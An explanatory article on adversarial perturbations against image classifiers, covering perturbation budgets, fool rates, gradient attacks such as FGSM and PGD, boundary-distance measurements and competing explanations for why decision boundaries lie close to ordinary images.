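# Why small perturbation budgets can still yield high fool rates against undefended image classifiers

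## Perturbation budgets, fool rates and undefended classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection researchers most often use to test classifiers, has 1,000 labels. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixel values, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. The main defense is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images so that the classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change by no more than a given amount. An undefended classifier is one trained only for accuracy on ordinary images.

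*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports an attack on an undefended classifier, CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions and that labels a photograph by picking the best-fitting caption from a list. CLIP labelled 61.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly before the attack. An attacker with full access to the model then changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. The fool rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the attack turns into errors, was therefore above 99.9%. The attack took only ten steps of computation per image.

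### From pixels to a decision

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. Scale each of them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier passes these numbers through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions and ends with one score per class, which researchers call a logit. The class with the highest logit is the answer. (Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged.)

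What matters to an attacker is how far the correct class is ahead. Write x for the image, y for its correct class and z for the logits. The logit margin is

m(x) = z(correct class) − z(highest-scoring other class).

The classifier is correct when the margin, m, is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes score equally, so an image that goes from correctly classified to misclassified crosses the boundary where m = 0. The gradient, g, lists how fast m changes as each pixel value changes. A large positive entry means that brightening that value slightly increases m a lot.

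Suppose, for simplicity, that images had only two pixel values and the classifier had only two classes, cat and dog. Each possible image is then a point in a square, with the first pixel value on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The decision boundary is a line with cats on one side and dogs on the other. The gradient at a cat image is an arrow pointing in the direction in which the cat score rises fastest relative to the dog score.

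Suppose a classifier answers "cat" when the margin m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.66 is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The cat picture (0.50, 0.40) has a margin of 0.04, and the gradient of the margin is (3, −2). Lowering the first value by 0.01 cuts the margin to 0.01, so the answer is still "cat". If the attacker also raises the second value by 0.01, the margin drops to −0.01 and the answer becomes "dog", because the effects of the two changes add up. In a 224 × 224 color photograph, the attacker can change 150,528 values at once.

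### Budgets and their units

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the size of a change is measured. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the usual definition of a successful attack in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. An attack succeeds if the top class for the perturbed image x + δ differs from the correct class and the norm of δ is at most ε.

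On the two-pixel sheet, an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move to any point in a square centred on the picture, and an ℓ2 budget to any point in a disc. An image's boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and it also depends on the norm. For the cat picture it is 0.008 in ℓ∞ and about 0.011 in ℓ2. With more pixels, the two norms can give very different sizes. Moving every value of a 224-by-224 photograph by 1/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.0039 and ℓ2 length 1.5, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is not comparable to an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5. From here on, ε without a named norm is an ℓ∞ budget on the scale from 0 to 1.

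Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255 (8 bits), so 1/255 is one step.

| ε | Steps of an 8-bit pixel value | ℓ2 length if all 150,528 values move by ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 (0.0039) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2/255 (0.0078) | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | about 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 (0.0157) | 4 | 6.1 |
| 0.03 | about 7.7 | 11.6 |
| 8/255 (0.0314) | 8 | 12.2 |
| 0.05 | about 12.8 | 19.4 |
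| 16/255 (0.0627) | 16 | 24.3 |

Some authors write the budget in whole steps, so that "ε = 8" means 8/255. Normalization can also make a budget misleading, and this is harder to notice. Most ImageNet classifiers first subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. An experimenter who perturbs the normalized image with ε = 0.01 therefore allows a change of only about 0.00225 in the original pixels, a little over half a step. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this problem by normalizing inside the classifier and setting every budget on the original 0-to-1 scale.

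Perturbations at the budgets at the top of the table are hard to see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how often people notice changes to an image. Their subjects almost always missed the smallest perturbations and noticed larger ones fairly regularly. An attacker may also face limits on the form of the perturbation, such as having to change every pixel in a square block (a tile) by the same amount.

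### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to learn from queries, each of which is one image submitted to the classifier. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) studies transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes perturbations on a substitute model and applies them to the target without using its gradient or querying it first.

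An attack is much more effective when it can use the target model's own gradients. Awad and colleagues transferred perturbations from four small undefended models to eight larger undefended ones at a budget of 16/255, and the targets still labelled 32.88% of the images correctly on average. The white-box attack on CLIP reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of only 1/255. The model and attack method were different, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much gradient access helps.

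Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class (any of 999 on ImageNet), while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong class, chosen in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted task is never harder. At 4/255, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measured 0.0% accuracy for an undefended CLIP model under both targeted and untargeted attacks, compared with 63.9% on clean images. However, accuracy counts every wrong class as an error, so it doesn't measure how often the targeted attack produced the class the attacker wanted.

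### Two gradient attacks

For a small perturbation, the margin changes by approximately the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … 

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. To lower the margin most, the attacker changes every pixel value by the full ε, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. The margin then falls by ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This product is the attainable margin change, the largest change in the margin that any allowed perturbation can produce if the linear approximation holds. In the two-pixel example it is 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05, which exceeds the margin of 0.04, so the attack works.

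The fast gradient sign method makes exactly this move, once. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, credit it to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy and write it in terms of the loss L, the penalty that training tries to reduce, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here ∇L is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel value, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. Raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin when there are only two classes. With a thousand classes, the two goals can require different changes to some pixels, because the loss includes every wrong class, while the margin includes only the leading one.

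One step is enough if the margin really is linear over the whole budget. In a deep network the slope changes along the way, and a direction that was best at the starting image may be poor halfway to the edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Starting from δ₀ = 0, or from a random point inside the budget, it repeats

δₜ₊₁ = P(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ, y))),

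where α is the step size and P, the projection, brings the perturbation back inside the budget by cutting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Implementations of both attacks also keep the resulting pixel values between 0 and 1. Awad and colleagues describe a step size of ε divided by the number of steps as the general practice. With that choice the perturbation can only just reach the limit at the last step, and the projection never has anything to do.

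Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used larger steps, of ε/4, on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. With ε = 4/255, the median image was misclassified after three steps, when no pixel value can have moved by more than three quarters of the budget. They also found that when PGD cannot fool the classifier on an image, it often ends up cycling through the same few points on the edge of the budget. Each update depends only on the current perturbation and involves no randomness, so once a perturbation repeats, the cycle will continue indefinitely and the experimenter can stop the attack.

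### Counting successes

The fool rate is calculated only over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, because the attacker has nothing to do on images that are already misclassified. In one ImageNet experiment in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, a defended classifier labelled 731 of 1,000 images correctly, so its fool rate is calculated over those 731.

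Many papers report robust accuracy instead: the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly and goes on labelling correctly under attack. The conversion is

fool rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy).

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a defended Swin-B classifier with 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its fool rate is 32.9%, which is the 26-point drop divided by clean accuracy. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100 gives 46.9%, but that figure includes images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Definitions vary between papers. *Almost for Free* (2026) counts every image whose predicted label changes, even if the original prediction was wrong, so comparing its success rates with the others requires care.

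A classifier can be fooled on an image at budget ε when the image's boundary distance is at most ε, so a perfect attack's fool rate would be the share of correctly labelled images that lie that close to the boundary. No attack is known to be perfect. Even at 1/255, if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, a 224-by-224 photograph has 3 to the power 150,528 permitted versions, a number with about 71,800 digits, so nobody can check them all. Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, since a stronger attack may be found later. It follows that a measured fool rate is a lower bound.

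Researchers often run AutoAttack to get close to the true value. It is a fixed set of four attacks: two variants of PGD, a third gradient attack that targets particular classes, and a query-based black-box attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Running the full set tends to make little difference on ImageNet, where Doldo and colleagues found that plain PGD typically gives a robust accuracy within 1% of AutoAttack's.

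| Classifier and test images | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fool rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, undefended, ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 61.5% | 0.0% | above 99.9% | *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* |
| CLIP after adversarial training, ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 48.4% | 28.1% | 41.9% | *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* |
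| WideResNet-28-10, undefended, CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 100% | Salvatore and colleagues |
| Swin-B, defended, ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 79.1% | 53.1% | 32.9% | *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* |

Only the first two rows share a budget and a test set. They show how much adversarial training improved this model's robustness and that it lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 points.

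The ResNet-50 result suggests that CLIP is not unusually fragile, even though it learned from captions and not from ImageNet's own labels. Hesse and colleagues provide broader evidence. They compared 326 ImageNet models and found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all of those without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy. Because these uniformly low scores made the models hard to rank, they based their ranking on the fast gradient sign method and ten-step PGD instead.

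## How many images lie within a small budget of the decision boundary

A perfect attack's fool rate at budget ε depends only on how many images lie that close to the decision boundary. (Exactly on the boundary the top two classes tie, so the attacker has to go very slightly past it, but the difference is too small to affect a measurement.) As a formula, the fool rate is

F(ε) = (correctly labelled images with boundary distance at most ε) ÷ (all correctly labelled images).

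The curve of fool rate against ε is a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of cases at or below each value. It never falls, and it climbs fastest where many images have similar distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the same information upside down, as the share of all test images whose boundary distance is greater than ε. An image that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero, so this curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls from there.

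In an invented example, ten correctly labelled images have ℓ∞ boundary distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9 and 4.0, in units of 1/255. The last column of the table gives the fool rates for a weaker attack that requires a perturbation 1.5 times the boundary distance for every image.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Images within the budget | Fool rate, perfect attack | Fool rate, weaker attack |
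| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 7 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

With a budget of one step of an 8-bit pixel value, an attack fools the classifier on seven of the ten images, but the most distant image needs four steps. That image pulls the mean distance up to 1.1, above the median of 0.7. The mean is therefore a poor guide to the budget needed to fool half the images. That budget is the median, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*.

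The weaker attack's fool rate is below the perfect attack's at every budget in the table. A real attack's curve can also fall below the true curve but never rise above it.

### Estimating the distance

To draw the curve, an experimenter needs a distance for each image. They can run an attack such as PGD at several budgets and search for the smallest budget that works. Or they can use a minimum-norm attack, which has no fixed budget and searches directly for the smallest perturbation that changes the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

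DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a minimum-norm attack. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how it works. For a correctly labelled image, the ℓ2 version goes as follows:

1. At the current image, compute how far the correct class is ahead of each wrong class, and the gradient of each of these gaps.
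2. Pretend that every gap is linear. The distance at which a gap closes is then the gap divided by the ℓ2 length of its gradient.
3. Choose the wrong class with the shortest such distance and move straight towards its boundary. If the gap is m and its gradient is g, the step is −(m ÷ ‖g‖₂²) g, where ‖g‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of g.
4. If the classifier still gives the original label, go back to the first step from the new position. Otherwise stop, add up all the steps, and take the size of the sum as the distance.

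For ℓ∞ distances, the second step divides by the gradient's ℓ1 norm, because the most a perturbation can change the margin is the budget times that norm. The cat picture from the previous section has a margin of 0.04 and a gradient of (3, −2), so its distance from the boundary is 0.04 ÷ 5 = 0.008 in ℓ∞ and 0.04 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.011 in ℓ2. DeepFool finds either distance in one step because that classifier is linear.

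Reaching the boundary takes more steps when the margin is curved. Suppose that an ℓ∞ move of size t in the best direction left the cat picture with a margin of 0.04 − 5t + 100t². The first step is again 0.008, but it leaves a margin of 0.0064. The margin now falls at a rate of 3.4 instead of 5, so the next step is 0.0019 and leaves 0.0004. A third, tiny step brings the total to 0.0100, where the boundary is, and a slight further push changes the label.

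The first step alone would have underestimated the distance to the boundary by a fifth. Mickisch and colleagues mention that Jiang and colleagues used a one-step version of DeepFool to estimate this distance in 2019. Such an estimate can be too short or too long because nobody has checked that the label changes at the end of the step.

The full attack checks that its perturbation changes the label, so the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the boundary distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Every attack, however good, gives only an upper bound, because failing to find a smaller perturbation does not prove that none exists.

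Proving an image's exact distance from the decision boundary is much harder than estimating it with an attack. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) cites a 2017 proof that computing this distance is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that replace negative numbers with zero. In practice, no known method is fast enough for every large network. Some methods can compute a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably cannot change. The true distance lies between this radius and the size of the smallest perturbation an attack has found that changes the label.

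DeepFool's upper bounds can be quite loose. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance that any attack in their benchmark had found. They then scored each attack by how close its whole curve came to the curve of these best distances, with 100% meaning that it matched the best distance on every image. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 46.8% for ℓ∞ distances, and the best attack, a version of PGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn, scored 97.6%. DeepFool stops at its first success instead of looking for a closer one, which also makes it about ten times faster. These scores are averages over one undefended and four defended classifiers, so we can't tell from them how far DeepFool overestimates distances on the undefended one.

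Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image tightens the bound. Scionis and colleagues built such combinations and tested them on 13 defended classifiers they had not used to choose the attacks. Tripling the computation raised the average ℓ∞ score, measured in much the same way, only from 99.29% to 99.57%. Strong attacks therefore seem to have almost stopped finding closer adversarial points. They could still all be missing the same closer points, since every attack in the pool follows gradients.

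### Distances during training

In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track images' distances from the decision boundary during training. Their main example was a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), they measured the average distance for 1,000 random images from both the training and test sets.

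Before training, the images were very close to the decision boundary. Their average distance from it jumped after the first epoch, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It was still falling late in training, when accuracy was barely improving. The average distance was nearly the same for training and test images throughout.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images were much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. As training went on, the boundary moved past some of the misclassified images, and the network began to label them correctly. These images were still very close to the boundary, so they lowered the average distance for correctly classified images. This explains part of the fall in that average, but the researchers don't think it explains all of it.

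DeepFool's looseness is a problem for this result, because the estate of the estimate may have fallen partly because DeepFool got better at finding short routes to the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues asked for a check with stronger attacks. They also reported the same trend for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, but left the CIFAR-10 results for a later version. The study is best read as early evidence, from small greyscale pictures, that ordinary training can bring the boundary closer while accuracy improves.

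### Distances in many directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far CIFAR-10 images lie from the decision boundary and asked in how many directions it is close. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and all distances are ℓ2.

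For each image, an optimizer searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. It then repeated the search, each time restricted to directions at right angles to those already found, until it had 50 for every image. Each search can miss a shorter perturbation, so these distances are upper bounds too.

If the boundary were flat, as in the two-pixel example, only the first search could succeed, because every direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the boundary. Finding 50 short routes means that the boundary bends around the image, or that the boundaries with several wrong classes are all close to the image.

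An appendix gives the network's accuracy after perturbations of various lengths in each of the first ten directions. Dividing by the clean accuracy of 95.25% turns these figures into the share of the 100 images that lie within each distance:

| ℓ2 distance | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
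| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column is a fool-rate curve. The median image lies within 0.25 of the boundary, probably a little more than 0.1 away, and only two images lie beyond 0.25. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.0018, less than half a step of an 8-bit pixel value. At 0.25, the change is a little over one step. Real perturbations are uneven and change some values by more.

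The table also implies that the mean distance is between about 0.06 and 0.19 for the first direction and between about 0.10 and 0.26 for the tenth. Even at the extremes of these ranges, the mean for the tenth direction would be less than five times the mean for the first. Paiton and colleagues found the same slow growth up to 50 directions, with most of the increase in the first few.

The optimizer had picked those directions because the boundary was close along them, so Paiton and colleagues also tested mixtures of them. For each number of directions, they drew 100 random combinations and searched along each one for the boundary. Distances again grew more slowly than the number of directions and varied fairly smoothly. For one test image, the mean distance over random combinations of all 50 directions was 0.0933. Across ten random seeds, this mean had a standard deviation of only 0.0007,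 so 100 samples were enough to estimate it.

They counted a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. For the ordinarily trained network, at least 40% of the sampled directions met this condition. The directions they dropped probably had longer distances, which would make the averages for random mixtures somewhat too low. The distances in the table don't have this problem, because the optimizer accepted only valid images.

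A WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network with ordinary training, gave nearly the same distances. Distances were longer on MNIST, where about 98% of the images were within 2.0 of the boundary in the first direction, eight times the distance that covered the same share of CIFAR-10 images. In the tenth direction, only about 5% were within 2.0. Paiton and colleagues call their MNIST results largely consistent with the rest, and distances did grow smoothly there as well, but the boundary was close in far fewer directions. Part of the difference may come from the search, which worked less well on MNIST because most pixels are close to pure black or pure white.

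### ImageNet, and the distance between real photographs

For ImageNet, the fool rates in the previous section already limit the median distance. If an attack fools a classifier on more than half of the images at budget ε, the median distance is at most ε. The attack on CLIP fooled it on over 99.9% of the images at 1/255, so the median is no more than one step of a pixel value, and so are nearly all of the individual distances. For the undefended ResNet-50, PGD took steps of 1/255 and needed three for the median image, which puts the median distance at 3/255 or less. Both figures are ceilings, and the true medians could be well below them. (The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues included an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 too, but its scores compare attacks with one another and don't translate into distances.)

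These distances can be compared with the distance between real photographs of different things. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image collections for the closest pairs with different labels. In Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet's classes, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.180 apart in ℓ∞, or 46 steps of a pixel value. No test image was closer than 0.224, or 57 steps, to a training image of another class. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.212 and 0.220. They also found a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet, which they treated as exceptions.

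A typical image is at most one step from CLIP's decision boundary, while the closest pair of photographs is more than 40 times that far apart. This ratio is approximate because the two figures come from different selections of ImageNet. The ℓ∞ distance can also exaggerate how different photographs are, because two nearly identical pictures count as far apart if a single pixel differs a lot.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that the closest two images from different classes, among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, are 3.61 apart in ℓ2 distance. Paiton and colleagues found that 98% of images were within 0.25 of the decision boundary in the same metric. The closest pair is therefore at least 14 times as far apart as almost any image is from the boundary, and a typical pair is even further apart.

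The boundary therefore doesn't have to lie this close to the photographs. Yang and colleagues prove this with a simple classifier that labels each input with the class of the nearest known image. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. If an attacker moves a known image by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. In Restricted ImageNet, the separation between classes is 0.180, so r is 0.09, or about 23 steps of a pixel value.

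Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers every image of a class only if the known images represent the class well, and that a larger collection might contain closer pairs. They argue that such pairs must be rare, since none turned up between the test and training sets apart from the few exceptions. The nearest-image rule also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new photograph that resembles no known image of its class. So the proof shows that a classifier with a much more distant boundary exists for these images, but it doesn't provide a way to train one that also recognises new photographs.

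## Why the decision boundary lies so close to ordinary images

Ordinary training leaves the decision boundary so close to photographs partly because tiny changes to all of a photograph's pixel values can add up to a large change in the margin. This happens only if the margin is sensitive to many pixel values at once, and researchers disagree about why training makes it so sensitive.

### The linear account

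Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attainable margin change is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The image reaches the boundary when this change equals the margin m, so its boundary distance is approximately

ε* = m ÷ ‖g‖₁.

Take a 224-by-224 photograph with a margin of 5 and gradient entries whose average size is 0.01. Changing one pixel value by 0.0033 moves the margin by about 0.000033, which is negligible next to 5. But the photograph has 150,528 values, so ‖g‖₁ is 1,505 and ε* is 5 ÷ 1,505 ≈ 0.0033, or 0.85/255. With a budget of 1/255, the attacker can lower the margin by 5.9, which is enough to change the label. (Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.)

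The margin of 5 and the average gradient of 0.01 are illustrative. Only their ratio matters, because multiplying all the logits by ten would multiply both numbers by ten without changing any label or distance. Measured distances give an idea of the ratio's size. In the attack on CLIP, nearly all the images were within 1/255 of the boundary. If the linear approximation holds for those images, ‖g‖₁ is at least 255 times the margin, so the average gradient entry is at least 0.0017 times the margin, compared with 0.002 times in the example.

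Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this argument in 2014. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" because a linear classifier responds to whatever matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the same result for a linear classifier with weights w that gives an image x the score w·x. Their perturbation has size 2|w·x| ÷ ‖w‖₁. This is twice ε* because it moves the image to an equal distance on the other side of the boundary.

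### Whether more pixels bring the boundary closer

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear classifier becomes vulnerable once its input has enough dimensions. If the average size of the weights stays the same, doubling the number of pixel values doubles ‖w‖₁, so the same budget changes the score by twice as much.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that doubling the number of pixels also doubles the score, so the ratio of score to ‖w‖₁ stays the same, and so does the boundary distance. They tested this on pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Misclassifying 99% of the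 test digits required perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, these are typical changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the change needed per pixel was almost the same with about 50 times as many pixels.

The enlarged digits contain no new detail, however, because Tanay and Griffin filled in the extra pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. Each new pixel adds to the score in the same way as its neighbours, so the margin grows in proportion to ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. But the margin can also stay constant while ‖w‖₁ grows. Networks usually start training with first-layer weights of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, which keeps the sums they compute about the same size for any image size. With d weights of this size, ‖w‖₁ is about √d, so if the margin stays constant, the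 distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its distance would be a seventh as long. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2019 that the loss gradients of many freshly initialized networks follow this square-root rule.

The number of pixels therefore matters only if ‖g‖₁ grows faster than the margin. In another experiment, Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on 100-by-100 pictures with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. Its weights were near zero for the left half and near 1 for the right half. If the weights are exactly 1 on the 5,000 right-half pixels and the boundary is midway between the classes, a white picture has a margin of 2,500 and ‖w‖₁ is 5,000, so ε* is 0.5. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then be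 unsure of the class too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

### Where the linear estimate fails

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and the logits are exactly linear inside each one. For two classes, Petersen and Zech prove that moving an image slightly more than m ÷ ‖g‖₂ against the gradient changes its label, provided that the image's linear region extends that far and no image of a different true class lies within that distance. The gradient changes past the edge of the region, so the estimate can be off, as in the curved example in the previous section.

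Salvatore and colleagues object to the linear account. If the margin were linear across the whole budget, the fast gradient sign method would do as well as PGD. PGD works better, so curvature must matter within the budgets attackers use. The formula for ε* is still a reasonable first estimate.

The formula also doesn't explain why the gradient is so large relative to the margin. A theorem by Petersen and Zech shows that ReLU networks can avoid this. For any finite set of images from two classes, some ReLU network labels them all correctly and has no adversarial example within half the distance between the closest two images of opposite classes. The network may have to be enormous, since its width grows with the number of pixel values times the number of images. Like the nearest-image classifier, it also isn't guaranteed to be accurate on new photographs. But its existence means that the steep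 gradients must come from the way networks learn from data.

### Boundary tilting

Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a fine checkerboard pattern is nearly absent from most photographs. Tanay and Griffin argue that a decision boundary can tilt far along such a low-variance direction without changing the labels of ordinary images.

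Suppose all cats have a first coordinate of 1, all dogs have a first coordinate of −1, and the second coordinate is 0 for every image. The natural boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each cat. Now rotate this line about the origin by an angle θ. Every cat is still on the correct side, but its distance from the line is cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. In the formula, the margin is unchanged, but the gradient has gained a large entry for a coordinate that never varies in the data.

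Real images vary a little in every direction that matters here, so tilting the boundary changes some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many for normally distributed data with variance 1 in the useful direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but cuts the typical distance to it by a factor of about six.

They argue that the boundary tilts when training overfits, meaning that training fits accidents of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. A nearly unused direction can separate a few awkward training images from the rest. To test this, they replaced 5% of the black-and-white-half pictures with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new pictures. With regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the SVM's boundary stayed within about 3 degrees of the boundary midway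 between the class averages. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training picture, including the noise, and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations could then change its answers, much as with deep networks.

The 3s and 7s showed the same pattern over seven levels of regularization. The tilt rose from about 4 degrees at the strongest level to about 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels, and at the three weakest levels it rose while training error approached zero. The extra tilt at these three levels was mainly along directions in which the digits vary little.

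Regularization helped only when Tanay and Griffin applied it to the raw pixel values. In one test, they first rescaled the data to have the same variance in every direction, which greatly magnified directions in which the data had barely varied. The resulting SVM had a test error of only 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its labels. High accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is far from them.

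All this evidence comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that the explanation extends to deep networks because the perturbations look similar, but they acknowledge that they don't know how to regularize a deep network well enough to test this. An explanation based on overfitting also fits poorly with the broad failure of undefended models, since the ImageNet models that failed in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues classify new photographs well.

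Tilting can also occur without overfitting. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilts that only fit noise from tilts that lower the error on new images. In the second case, the classifier tilts towards a faint direction because that direction carries information about the class.

### Useful but non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that faint directions can be useful for classification. It defines a feature as any quantity computed from an image that correlates with the image's class. A feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if a small perturbation can make it point to a different class. The shape of an ear, for example, is robust. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels, with an amplitude of about one step of a pixel value, could be just as informative to a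 classifier, but an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can erase it or replace it with another class's texture.

Ordinary training adjusts a network to use whatever patterns predict the label, whether or not people can see them. A network that relies on a faint texture has to amplify it, which makes the gradient norm ‖g‖₁ large and brings the boundary close to the image.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with deliberately wrong labels. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five collections of medical images, including scans, X-rays and tissue samples:

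1. Train a network on the ordinary training images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a target class at random and use PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to make the network output that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a specialist, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this set and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

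The new labels are systematically related only to the patterns that PGD added to the training images, not to the images' visible content. If the patterns were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should do no better than chance on ordinary images.

On tissue images from nine classes, the second network reached 59.24% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on the other three collections were also well above chance.

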